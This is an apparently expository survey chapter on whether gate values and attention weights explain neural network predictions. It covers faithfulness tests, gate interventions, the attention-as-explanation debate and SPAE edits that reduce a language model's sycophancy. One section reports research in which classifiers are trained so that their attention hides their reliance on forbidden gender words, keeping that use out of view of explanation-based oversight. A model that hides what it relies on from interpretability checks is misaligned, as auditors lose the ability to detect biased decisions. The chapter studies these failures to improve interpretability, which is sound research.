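If a gate value comes from a long computation, then "the network kept the heart attack because the gate was open" is at best a partial explanation. *The Homunculus in Deep Learning* (Fan, 2026) compares this kind of explanation to the old mistake of explaining vision by an observer inside the head who watches the images from the eyes, which leaves unexplained how the observer sees. A gated network computes its gates from the current input and the previous state, which is the same kind of recurrent computation that the gates are meant to help. Fan asks why networks can learn good gates at all, but the same regress arises when explaining a single prediction.

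In Lakretz and colleagues' English network, the behavior of the number units' gates can be traced one step further back, to another unit. Unit 1150 is active from the subject to the verb and has unusually strong connections to the gates of both number units. While active, it pushes their forget gates open and their input gates shut. This keeps the input gate shut at "car" and links the gate to the structure of the sentence. The study does not trace what keeps unit 1150 active.

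The regress is harmless if it soon reaches a simple rule. Fan's experiments test whether gates learn such a rule when the relevant inputs are known in advance. The network reads a sequence of symbols and has to report whether the first and last, each a 0 or a 1, differ. The symbols in between are filler drawn from eight other symbols. The classifier receives only the final state, so the network has to carry the first symbol to the end.

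Gates alone do not solve this task. When trained only on sequences of this kind, simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs all dropped to chance as the sequences got longer, although the GRUs and LSTMs did so at greater lengths. Fan attributes this to the training signal, which has to travel back through every later step to teach an early gate to stay closed. If each step passes on 90% of the signal, about 0.003% is left after 99 steps.

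Fan then changed 40% of the training sequences so that both relevant symbols came near the end, but kept the test sequences as hard as before. GRUs and LSTMs remained accurate at much greater lengths, while simple recurrent networks still fell to near chance. Fan examined one GRU from each training setup, using sequences of 100 symbols. In Fan's version of the GRU, an update gate near 1 copies the old state and a gate near 0 writes new content.

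| | Trained on hard sequences only | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new sequences | Near chance | Rose together with training accuracy |
| Update gate | No clear difference between filler and relevant symbols | High for filler, low for 0 and 1 |
| Change in the state | Filler changed it at least as much as the relevant symbols | Small for filler, large for 0 and 1 |

For the GRU trained on the mixture, a gate plot would pick out exactly the right inputs. The other GRU also kept improving on its training sequences, but apparently by memorising them, and its gates did not track relevance. Its gate plots would therefore not explain its answers on those sequences, even though many of the answers were correct. A network must at least perform well on new data before its gate plots can be read as a guide to relevance.

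This result comes from one pair of runs, with gate values averaged over the units of a small network, and Fan did not test what happens when the gates are changed. The task also suits gates unusually well, because a symbol's identity determines whether it matters, while the relevance of a diagnosis depends on the drug and the rest of the record.

In a further experiment, Fan added a second pair of relevant symbols, 2 and 3, and gave the networks easy sequences only for that pair. The gated networks also improved on sequences with 0 and 1, but not as much as when both pairs had easy sequences. Fan interprets this to mean that learning to ignore filler carries over from one pair to the other, but the networks must learn to recognise each relevant symbol separately. This suggests that a similar network could correctly close its gate at minor diagnoses and still miss an important one that was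 rare in training.

### When a closed gate proves that an input had no influence

Fan's GRU is one of the few networks in which closed gates can prove that an input didn't matter. Its update is

```
h_t = z_t * h_(t-1) + (1 - z_t) * candidate
```

If z is 1 in every unit, the new state equals the old one. The state is all that the network carries forward and all that the classifier receives, so deleting the step would give exactly the same output. Real gates only come close to 1. If every z is at least 0.99, no number in the state changes by more than 0.02, because the state and the candidate both lie between −1 and 1. A later step with large weights could still amplify that difference, so nearly closed gates are strong evidence, but not proof, that the step didn't affect the output. A high average doesn't show that every gate is nearly closed, since ten gates with an average of 0.9 may include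 one that is fully open.

Other networks need more than a closed gate, though some designs remove the extra routes on purpose.

| Network | What has to hold for a step to leave no trace |
|---|---|
| One-layer GRU, output from the final state | Every update gate copies the old state |
| LSTM with content and gates from the current input only, output from the final state | Every input gate is 0, and every forget gate is 1 |
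| Ordinary LSTM, output from the final state | The same, and the output gates leave the state passed to the next step unchanged |
| DNC and DMNC | The write gate is 0, and the input changes neither the controller's state nor what it reads |
| Gated DeltaNet without attention | In every head of every layer, the write gate is 0 and the forget gate is 1, and the short convolution passes nothing to later tokens |
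| Hybrid language model | The same, and no attention layer retrieves anything from the token |

In the DMNC, the condition fails at almost every step because the LSTM controller updates its state with each code it reads. In a hybrid model with hundreds of heads, probably no token meets the condition.

Even a proof of this kind shows only that deleting an entry would leave the output unchanged. Replacing the entry might still change the output, because the gate closed in response to that particular code and might have opened for a different one. If the gates of a suitable GRU close completely at "dizziness", the network would have made the same recommendation without that entry, but it might have made a different one if the entry had been "stroke".

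## Testing a write-gate explanation

Only a few simple networks meet the conditions under which a closed gate proves that an input had no influence. In every other network, a gate plot offers at most a hypothesis about why the network gave its answer. Researchers have tested such hypotheses by comparing the gates with known structure in the data or with an algorithm the network might have learned, and by changing the input or the gates and measuring the effect on the output. Agreement with known structure is the weakest evidence for an explanation, and a change to the gates that has the expected effect on the output is the strongest.

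### Agreement with a known structure

Speech is convenient for this kind of test because some collections of recordings mark the boundaries between phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. Wang, Chung and Lee (2017), in *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks to reproduce recorded speech frame by frame, without giving them the boundaries. They averaged the values of each type of gate over the 32 units of a layer and predicted a boundary wherever the average rose most sharply.

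They scored the predictions with the R-value, which penalises marking too many boundaries and gives a perfect prediction 100. The penalty is needed because a rule that marks a boundary every 40 milliseconds scores 71 on F1, the more common measure, but 31 on the R-value.

| Source of the predicted boundaries | R-value |
|---|---|
| GRU update gate | 82.5 |
| Clustering, without gates | 81.6 |
| LSTM forget gate | 79.2 |
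| GRU reset gate | 78.9 |
| A network's error in predicting the next frame | 76.1 |
| LSTM input gate | 70.8 |
| A boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.2 |
| LSTM output gate | 62.0 |

The GRU's update gate gave the best boundaries of any gate, so its values aren't noise. But clustering did almost as well without any gates, so the boundaries are fairly easy to find in the sound itself, and a gate could track them just by responding to abrupt changes in its input. The LSTM's input gate, which is the most similar to the write gate, did 11 points worse than clustering. None of these scores measures whether the network needs the gate's response to reproduce the sound.

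A match means even less if the structure is part of the input. In *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, Wu and King (2016) trained an LSTM to generate speech from a description of the text. The average of its 256 forget gates peaked at phoneme boundaries. But the description included the identity of each phoneme and the current position within it, so the network did not have to discover the boundaries. Wu and King call the match unsurprising.

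They also trained versions of the network that each lacked one gate and asked 30 listeners which speech sounded more natural. Listeners preferred the full LSTM to the version without a forget gate by 74.3% to 20.3%. Against the version without an input gate, the difference was not significant (46.7% to 42.3%). Removing a gate before training shows whether a network can learn the task without it, not whether a network that has the gate uses it. Still, a plot of the input gate would be a weak explanation of the network's speech if a network without that gate sounds about as natural.

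Agreement tests also need a simple baseline. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading*, used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. They predicted each scan from the memory state of an LSTM that had read the same words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions had a similarity of 0.862 with the real scans, but predictions from a plain average of the word vectors, which uses no gates, reached 0.817. Agreement seemed to improve when the researchers fixed the forget gates open, although the forget gate was the only gate that mattered in Wu and King's networks. A gate type's importance in one task is therefore a poor guide to its importance in another.

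### Agreement with a hypothesised algorithm

A complete algorithm makes more specific predictions than a set of boundaries. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, tried to identify the algorithms that two memory-augmented networks had learned. One was a Neural Turing Machine with 20 slots, and the other had a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item on top. The first task was to read a sequence of binary vectors and output it in reverse. The training sequences had at most five items, but both networks also learned to reverse longer ones.

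The researchers ran each network on 500 sequences of the same length and averaged the gates of its LSTM controller. For the Neural Turing Machine, they also averaged the positions at which it wrote and read. The gates changed abruptly at the marker that ends the input. The write position moved through the slots in one direction during the input, and the read position moved back during the output. From these averages they wrote pseudocode, which amounts to:

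1. Write each item to the next slot, starting at slot 17 and continuing from slot 0 after slot 19.
2. At the end marker, move the read position to the last slot written.
3. Output the content of that slot, move back one slot, and repeat.

The pseudocode predicts what each slot contains, such as the third item in slot 19. To check these predictions, the researchers collected the contents of one slot at the same step from all 500 runs and labelled each with its predicted item. They plotted the contents with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. Contents with the same label formed clear clusters, whereas labels from a wrong hypothesis were mixed together.

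The clusters are needed because average positions can mislead. A write split evenly between slots 0 and 10 has an average position of 5, where the network writes nothing. But the clusters show only that an item is in a slot, not that the network retrieves it from there. Swapping the contents of slot 19 between two runs would test this. If the network retrieves the third item from that slot, only that item should change in the output. The researchers did not try this swap or change any gates.

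The second task was arithmetic without brackets, such as 8 + 6 × 3. Only the network with the stack could handle expressions longer than those in training, and its controller gates peaked at plus and minus signs. The pseudocode for this network is more complicated and keeps some intermediate results in the controller. While the network works out 6 × 3, the stack holds the pending "6 ×" and the controller holds the pending "8 +". If the pseudocode is right, the algorithm itself lets some information bypass the stack, and a plot of the stack's contents at that point would omit the 8 even though the answer depends on it.

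### Deleting or keeping parts of the input

Changing the input tests whether the network depends on the parts that an explanation singles out. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two measures. Let p be the probability of the answer that the network originally gave:

```
comprehensiveness = p(whole input) - p(input without the important parts)
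sufficiency       = p(whole input) - p(important parts alone)
```

Suppose a network recommends aspirin to a patient with ten diagnoses, and a gate plot has its two highest values at the heart attack and the abdominal pain. If these are the important diagnoses, removing them should lower the predicted probability of aspirin, and keeping only them should leave it nearly the same. Comprehensiveness measures the first change and sufficiency measures the second, so a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

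| Diagnoses in the record | Probability of aspirin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.80 | |
| All but the top two | 0.50 | Comprehensiveness 0.30 |
| Only the top two | 0.75 | Sufficiency 0.05 |
| All but a random two | 0.70 | Comprehensiveness 0.10 |
| Only a random two | 0.55 | Sufficiency 0.25 |

In this invented case, the gate plot does well on both measures. The random choices show how much of each score comes from deleting any two diagnoses. DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, so that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off.

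They compared attention weights with two other ways of scoring words. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's vector, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. The table gives comprehensiveness on four of their seven datasets.

| Task | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
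| Checking claims | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Comparing two sentences | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| Reading reports of clinical trials | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

LIME and gradients beat attention on all seven datasets. LIME has an advantage here, since it learns from altered texts and the test also alters texts. The results on clinical trial reports show that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge widely. The attention weights agreed much better than random scores with the evidence that people had marked (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect), yet removing the words with the highest weights made no difference to the prediction. However, the classifier was poor at this task, so there may have been little for any explanation to find.

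Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the network's answer stays the same when only the important parts remain, so a high sufficiency score is good in that paper. La Rosa and colleagues ran the same kind of sufficiency test on memory tracking, giving the network a single premise of a story.

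### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting words creates inputs that the network never saw in training and is unlikely to meet in real use (*Gender Bias in Explainability*, 2025). Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) measures sufficiency by averaging over inputs that keep between 5% and 50% of the words. At 5%, a 200-word review shrinks to ten words. If the network's confidence falls, the cause may be the strangeness of the input rather than the missing evidence.

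Deleting entries from a medical record can cause the same problem. Records vary in length, so a patient with nine diagnoses instead of ten is not unusual. But deleting every heart condition while keeping the bypass surgery produces a combination that may never have appeared in the training data. A random baseline corrects for some of this, because random deletions also create strange records, though not necessarily equally strange ones.

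Words can also be weakened instead of deleted. The soft versions of the two measures set random entries of each word's vector to zero, with a probability that depends on the word's score. For soft sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its entries. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that such tests can unfairly penalise some methods because they remove more information for some methods than for others. Gates are particularly prone to this problem because they don't have to sum to 1. If one network's gates average 0.8 and another's average 0.2, the soft sufficiency test keeps four times as much of the first network's input, regardless of which network's gates rank the inputs better. The paper corrects for this by normalising for the amount of information the test is expected to remove.

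The choice of input change also determines what a test measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a measure called infidelity, the average squared difference between the output change an explanation predicts and the actual output change. Infidelity tests robustness to noise if the input change is small random noise, and the effect of removal if the input change removes a few features. Raw gate values don't suit this measure because a gate of 0.9 doesn't predict how much the output will fall. Comparing rankings makes more sense for gates.

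Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the out-of-distribution problem part of their definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful under this definition if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** Its scores predict the effects of a chosen set of interventions, within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity.** The model's training included the altered states that these interventions create, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

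Their own model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in masked words, so an input with some words masked is normal for it. An already trained DMNC was not trained this way. For it, deleting one diagnosis might count as valid, but keeping only two out of ten probably would not. Under the definition, faithfulness also depends on the chosen interventions, so an explanation may be faithful for deletions but not for replacements.

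### Changing one gate

A write-gate explanation attributes an output to what the network wrote, so the most direct test is a gate intervention, which changes the gate's value at one step, reruns the network, and compares the new output with the original. Suppose lowering the gate at the heart attack code from 0.9 to 0.2 reduces the probability of aspirin from 0.80 to 0.62, while deleting the code reduces it to 0.45. Writing the diagnosis strongly to memory then mattered for this recommendation, but lowering the gate had only about half the effect of deleting the code. The rest may come from bypass routes or from the weaker write that remains.

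The result depends on the new gate value and on whether later gates can change in response. Ordinary training never forces a gate to exactly zero, so a value that the gate took at the same position in another patient's record is safer than zero. If later gates can change, the test measures the full effect of the change, including its effects on later writes. If the researcher holds them at their original values, the test measures something closer to the effect of the one write.

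Lakretz and colleagues came closest to such a test among the gate-plot studies described earlier, because they also removed the LSTM units whose gates they plotted. But removing a unit eliminates its whole contribution, not just one write.

### Changing many gates in a language model

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, changed write gates in current language models to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's unsupported opinion. In their test, a prompt can contain a question, a passage that supports one answer, and a remark from the user that favours another. The researchers altered some passages to contradict what the model learned in training. In those cases, the correct answer is the one the passage supports.

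Their method, SPAE, first has the model quote the user's remark and the relevant part of the passage. It then answers the original prompt with altered write gates at the quoted tokens. With the settings for Qwen3.5-9B, the new gates are:

```
user's remark:   new gate = 0.3 x gate
passage:         new gate = gate + 0.5 x (1 - gate)
```

A gate of 0.6 thus becomes 0.18 in the remark and 0.8 in the passage. SPAE also reduces attention to the remark and increases attention to the passage.

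One question was when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built in Cleveland. The model's own answer was 1995, the altered passage supported 1987, and the user said a professor had claimed it was 2010. Qwen3.8-27B answered 2010. With SPAE, it answered September 1987. With the same edits at an equal number of random tokens, it again answered 2010.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. Selectivity is the rate of following the passage minus the rate of following the user, calculated before rounding.

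| | Follows the user's wrong answer (%) | Follows the altered passage (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24.5 | 50.5 | 26.1 |
| SPAE | 6.0 | 60.2 | 54.1 |
| Same edits at random tokens | 30.2 | 42.0 | 11.8 |

The random control shows that the location of the edits matters, because randomly placed edits of the same kind and number made the model worse than no edits. It does not show how much of the effect comes from the write gates, because SPAE also changes attention at the same tokens.

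He and colleagues only partly separate the effect of the gates from the effect of attention. With the attention settings fixed, they varied how far SPAE raises the gates in the passage. The model followed the passage 59.6% of the time with these gates at their normal values, 60.2% with them moved halfway to 1, and 65.1% with them fully open. Opening the gates fully added 5.5 percentage points, or about 20 of 364 answers, while moving them halfway, as in the main results, added about two. The researchers did not report a similar comparison for lowering the gates at the user's remark, because one number controls both how far those gates are lowered and how much attention is reduced.

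Other results suggest that attention can produce most of the gain in selectivity. SPAE raised selectivity from 18.9 to 49.4 in Qwen2.5-14B, which has no write gates, a slightly larger gain than in Qwen3.5-9B. In tests with a two-turn conversation, the best settings for Qwen3.5-4B did not change the write gates, and selectivity still rose from 25.0 to 49.6.

The clearest evidence that writes through the gates affect replies comes from a test in which He and colleagues removed all attention to the user's remark in Qwen3.5-9B and also closed the write gates at the remark's tokens. In 52 of 55 cases, the reply was identical to the one the model gave when they deleted the remark from the prompt. Removing attention alone did not reproduce deletion, because 24 of the model's 32 layers still wrote the remark to their memories. He and colleagues don't report how much these writes affect the replies.

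Even a version of SPAE that changed only the gates would not test a gate plot, because SPAE selects tokens by their meaning, not by their gate values. The experiment would have been the same whether the gates at the professor's claim were high, low or average before the edit. To support a gate plot, an experiment would have to show that gate values predict which tokens have the largest effects.

### Why control over behaviour does not explain one prediction

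In Mia and Amini's experiment on Qwen3.5, doubling the forgetting rate shortened reasoning by 12.2 to 22.6% on MATH-Dev, a set of 200 mathematics problems. The edit squares every forget gate, so a gate that is always 0.99 becomes 0.98, and a stored item fades to half its strength in 34 tokens instead of 69, ignoring what later writes erase.

Halving the forgetting rate lengthened reasoning on the same problems by 31.7 to 55.4%. Reasoning length changed in the expected direction in 53 of the 54 combinations of model, benchmark and forgetting rate. On 500 problems not used to choose the edit, doubling the rate shortened reasoning by 11.7 to 18.6%.

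This is good evidence that forgetting affects the length of reasoning, although Mia and Amini did not run a control that randomly speeds up forgetting in some heads and slows it in others. They also caution that they have not shown why the length changes. Phrases a model uses to recheck its work were about as frequent as before, so it is unclear which reasoning steps disappeared.

But the average effect of editing every recurrent layer is not enough to identify the token whose fading made the model stop earlier on one problem. Similarly, suppose someone closed all the write gates in a drug-recommendation network and found that it recommended aspirin to fewer heart patients. This would show that memory matters for aspirin recommendations in general, but not why the network recommended aspirin to a particular patient. The network might have used only the controller's final state for one patient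 and relied on one of ten diagnoses in memory for another.

An edit can also produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the unedited model does not use. When Young inserted oversized writes into a small Qwen3.5 model, unlikely words appeared in its text. This shows that such writes can cause unlikely words, but not that they do so when the model generates text without edits.

### A protocol for testing a gate plot

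The following tests would show whether the gate values of a network like the DMNC rank the inputs by their importance for individual predictions.

1. **State the claim in advance.** Specify whether a high gate value means more writing, which output the plot should explain, and whether the claim concerns ranking or removal. Use several hundred examples that played no part in training.
2. **Compare the gates with random and shuffled ones.** Calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the gate values, for random scores, and for the same gate values shuffled among the steps of the example. Also try gate values taken from other patients at the same positions. These keep any drift along the list but have no connection with this patient's diagnoses. If they do as well as the real gates, the plot reflects position and not severity.
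3. **Train several networks.** Use at least five sets of random starting weights and compare the gate rankings of networks with similar accuracy. Madsen and colleagues note that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory explanations of the same input. If the rankings disagree, a plot may still describe one network, but it is not evidence about which diagnoses matter medically.
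4. **Change one gate at a time.** For each example, replace the gate at each step with a value from another example and record the change in the output, including its direction. Report how often the step with the highest gate also has the largest effect, and not just the average effect.
5. **Compare the gates with methods that ignore them.** Rank the same inputs by gradients, by LIME and by the effect of deleting each input. If these rankings predict the effects of new changes to the input better than the gates do, use them instead.

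For a patient with ten diagnoses, changing each gate and deleting each diagnosis takes 20 extra runs, which requires little compute for a small network. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, changing every write gate separately for a text of 1,000 tokens would take 768,000 runs. Changing all the gates at a token together reduces this to 1,000. Tests of such a hybrid model should also remove attention to the token, both with the gates unchanged and with them changed. Comparing the three modified runs for a token with the unmodified run shows the effect of the gates alone, of attention alone and of both together. The experiments with SPAE lack this comparison.

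## The dispute over attention weights and what it means for gates

Researchers have tested attention weights far more thoroughly than write gates. Much of this work comes from a dispute that began in 2019 over whether a plot of attention weights explains a prediction. Some objections apply equally to gates, while others depend on features that gates lack.

### Do attention weights track importance?

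In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions. Their main model reads a text with a bidirectional LSTM, which produces one vector per word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

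For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient, and by leave-one-out, which measures how much deleting one word changes the prediction. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives averages for some of their tasks.

| Task | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no LSTM |
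|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hockey or baseball, baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 69% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace don't treat either measure as the truth, and they acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to τ. But noise alone would not explain why attention agreed so much better with gradients in a model without the LSTM.

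Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that give the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model's attention highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the output at 0.01, and randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They also searched systematically for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 0.69, and for many texts it came close to the maximum.

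Hospital notes were an exception. When the model had identified a patient as diabetic, changing the weights usually did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes reveal the diagnosis.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the attention layer's input vectors by importance, regardless of which words those vectors reflect. They set weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In models that attend to sentences, removing the highest weight changed the decision more often than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed it. This may be partly because several sentences can each reveal, for example, that a question is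 about sports.

Serrano and Smith also removed weights in ranked order until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. Sixteen of their models had an encoder, a component that mixes context into each vector before attention. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Models that attend to hundreds of words often kept their decision until the removals had reached far into the small weights, so the decision did not depend only on the few words a plot would highlight.

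### The objection that weights belong to a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text, so no trained network had produced the new weights. The search also had a lot of freedom, because an average film review has 179 words and many combinations of 179 weights give the same single-number output. The objection resembles Madsen and colleagues' validity condition, which requires training to have prepared the model for the altered states used in a test.

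Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. They first gave every word the same weight, to check whether a task needs attention at all. This lowered F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They dropped the news tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

Eight networks trained from different random starting weights showed how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied little on short film reviews but widely on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive when an adversary finds very different weights for those notes.

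Finally, they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention:

```
loss = difference in predictions - λ x difference in attention
```

Such networks exist, and one matched the original's F1 on long film reviews (0.906 against 0.902) with an average attention divergence of 0.405. But for the same change in predictions, the trained adversaries generally could not move attention as far as Jain and Wallace's search had.

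Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the adversaries' weights mark informative words by giving the weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. The table shows that model's F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
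| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights improved performance on every task, so they aren't arbitrary. The adversary's weights performed worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews, but they did not hurt performance on the anaemia task, where they had stayed closer to the original weights.

This test shows whether weights mark informative words, but not whether the network relied on those words. The adversary for long film reviews was as accurate as the original, with an F1 of 0.905, even though its weights were poor at marking informative words. An LSTM can evidently classify reviews well while attending mostly to uninformative words, presumably because it has already spread the relevant information across the vectors.

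Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that adversarial weights exist for some tasks and that this should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. But they argue that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, and that attention can provide one of several. Whether adversarial training finds such weights also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that it did not produce different weights for answering questions or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

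### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can hide a model's use of a forbidden feature. Their classifiers read short biographies and decided whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made words such as "she" and "Mr" useful clues. During training they added a penalty:

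```
penalty = -λ log(1 - share of attention on forbidden words)
```

Manipulating an LSTM classifier reduced the share of its attention on gender words from 50.3% to 0.08%, while its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The same kind of classifier reached only 93.3% accuracy without those words, so the manipulated one was probably still using them.

Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66% of the predictions with the original attention and for none with the manipulated attention. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions, giving the manipulated version 2.67 out of 4, not far below the original's 3.00. An adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored only 1.00, because it usually put all its attention on a single uninformative word.

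The manipulation sometimes lowers accuracy. When the researchers joined film reviews to unrelated sentences and penalised attention to the reviews, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. BERT, a larger Transformer model, stayed at about 90%.

Pruthi and colleagues also investigated how the models got around the penalty. On a task that depends entirely on pronouns, they set the attention on those pronouns to exactly zero after training. The LSTM still got over 99% right, because it had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A model without recurrence fell to about 50%, because it had relied on the little attention that remained on the pronouns and made up for the low weights by lengthening the pronouns' vectors.

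### A case where reading attention helped

Attention can still lead researchers to a real fault. For *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) wrote short stories based on psychologists' false-belief experiments. In one kind, Sally leaves the room knowing that the milk is in the fridge, and Anne moves it to the pantry. In another, Anne then leaves too, and Sally returns and finds the milk in the pantry.

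They tested a memory network that stores each sentence and uses the question to decide which sentences to attend to. Its median accuracy was close to 100% when the question was where Anne thinks Sally will look. When the question was where Sally will look, which people find easier, it was only about 50% for these two kinds of story.

In *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models* (2018), Burns and colleagues analysed the network's attention to explain this contradiction. They concluded that answering a question correctly amounts to recognising which kind of story the network has read. The question about Sally requires this because its answer is the fridge in the first story and the pantry in the second, whereas the question about Anne has the same answer in both.

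An experiment by Nematzadeh and colleagues supports this explanation without relying on attention. They changed the labels so that the question about Sally also had the same answer in both kinds of story, and median accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

### Attention in language models

Language models have hundreds of attention heads, and some are much more informative than others. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), the model Phi-3.5-mini reports the lengths of a kicker's field goals in an American football game. One head attends to the correct numbers in the match report, 27, 21 and 25, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated text.

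Their method learns how much to trust each head. The score of a sentence is a weighted sum:

```
score = θ_1 x attention in head 1 + θ_2 x attention in head 2 + ...
```

The method learns the coefficients θ by deleting random parts of the input in a set of training examples and measuring how the probability of the model's response changes. It can then score a new text without any deletions. It performs about as well as approaches that make many deletions for every new text, whereas a plain average over heads can be quite inaccurate. Attention therefore contains information about importance, but learning how to extract it requires deletions.

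*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate which regions of an image a model relies on, with 1,152 attention values per region for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. The method learns only from examples the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable for explaining mistakes. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests several ways of ranking a model's reasoning steps, including one based on changing attention. It removes the top-ranked steps and measures how much less likely the later text becomes.

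Average attention can miss the cause of a failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The average attention on the words "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These figures are averages over all heads, so individual heads might still differ.

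Results like these have moved researchers from viewing attention to changing it, a shift that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help carry context forward through a text by raising the attention score of every such token in all layers and heads. In the two models for which they give figures, the average weight on these tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 and from 0.0112 to 0.0139, relative increases of 16% and 24%. The tokens' share of all attention rose by far fewer percentage points.

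The extra attention did not significantly help GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2. In OPT-1.3B, it helped by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and hurt by up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA got worse by up to 5 points, but that test used only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects a computation that happens elsewhere, and that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain.

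This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The paper confirms the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but reports null effects at 40 to 90 tokens. It is also unclear whether the test measured behaviour, because the percentage points refer to "degradation", which the methods section defines as the fall in attention with distance, not as a loss of accuracy.

In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya did measure behaviour, testing whether models ranked the right name above three others from the same text. They argue that the loss of attention with distance did not predict success, but their main comparison suggests that it did. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B had lost less attention than the smaller LLaMA (82% against 90%) and succeeded more often (84% against 58.5%).

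Attention can affect behaviour, as He and colleagues showed with a method for reducing sycophancy in a model without write gates. They targeted the user's remark and the relevant passage, whereas Dangal and Shakya changed every function word in the text.

### Could other gates give the same output?

For gates, the equations give part of the answer. The DNC's write gate scales both erasing and adding, so different gate values can produce exactly the same change to memory. For example, a gate of 0.8 with an erase vector of (0.5, 0.5) and a write vector of (10, 5) has the same effect on memory as a gate of 0.4 with vectors of (1, 1) and (20, 10). Only the DNC's records of which slots it has used would differ.

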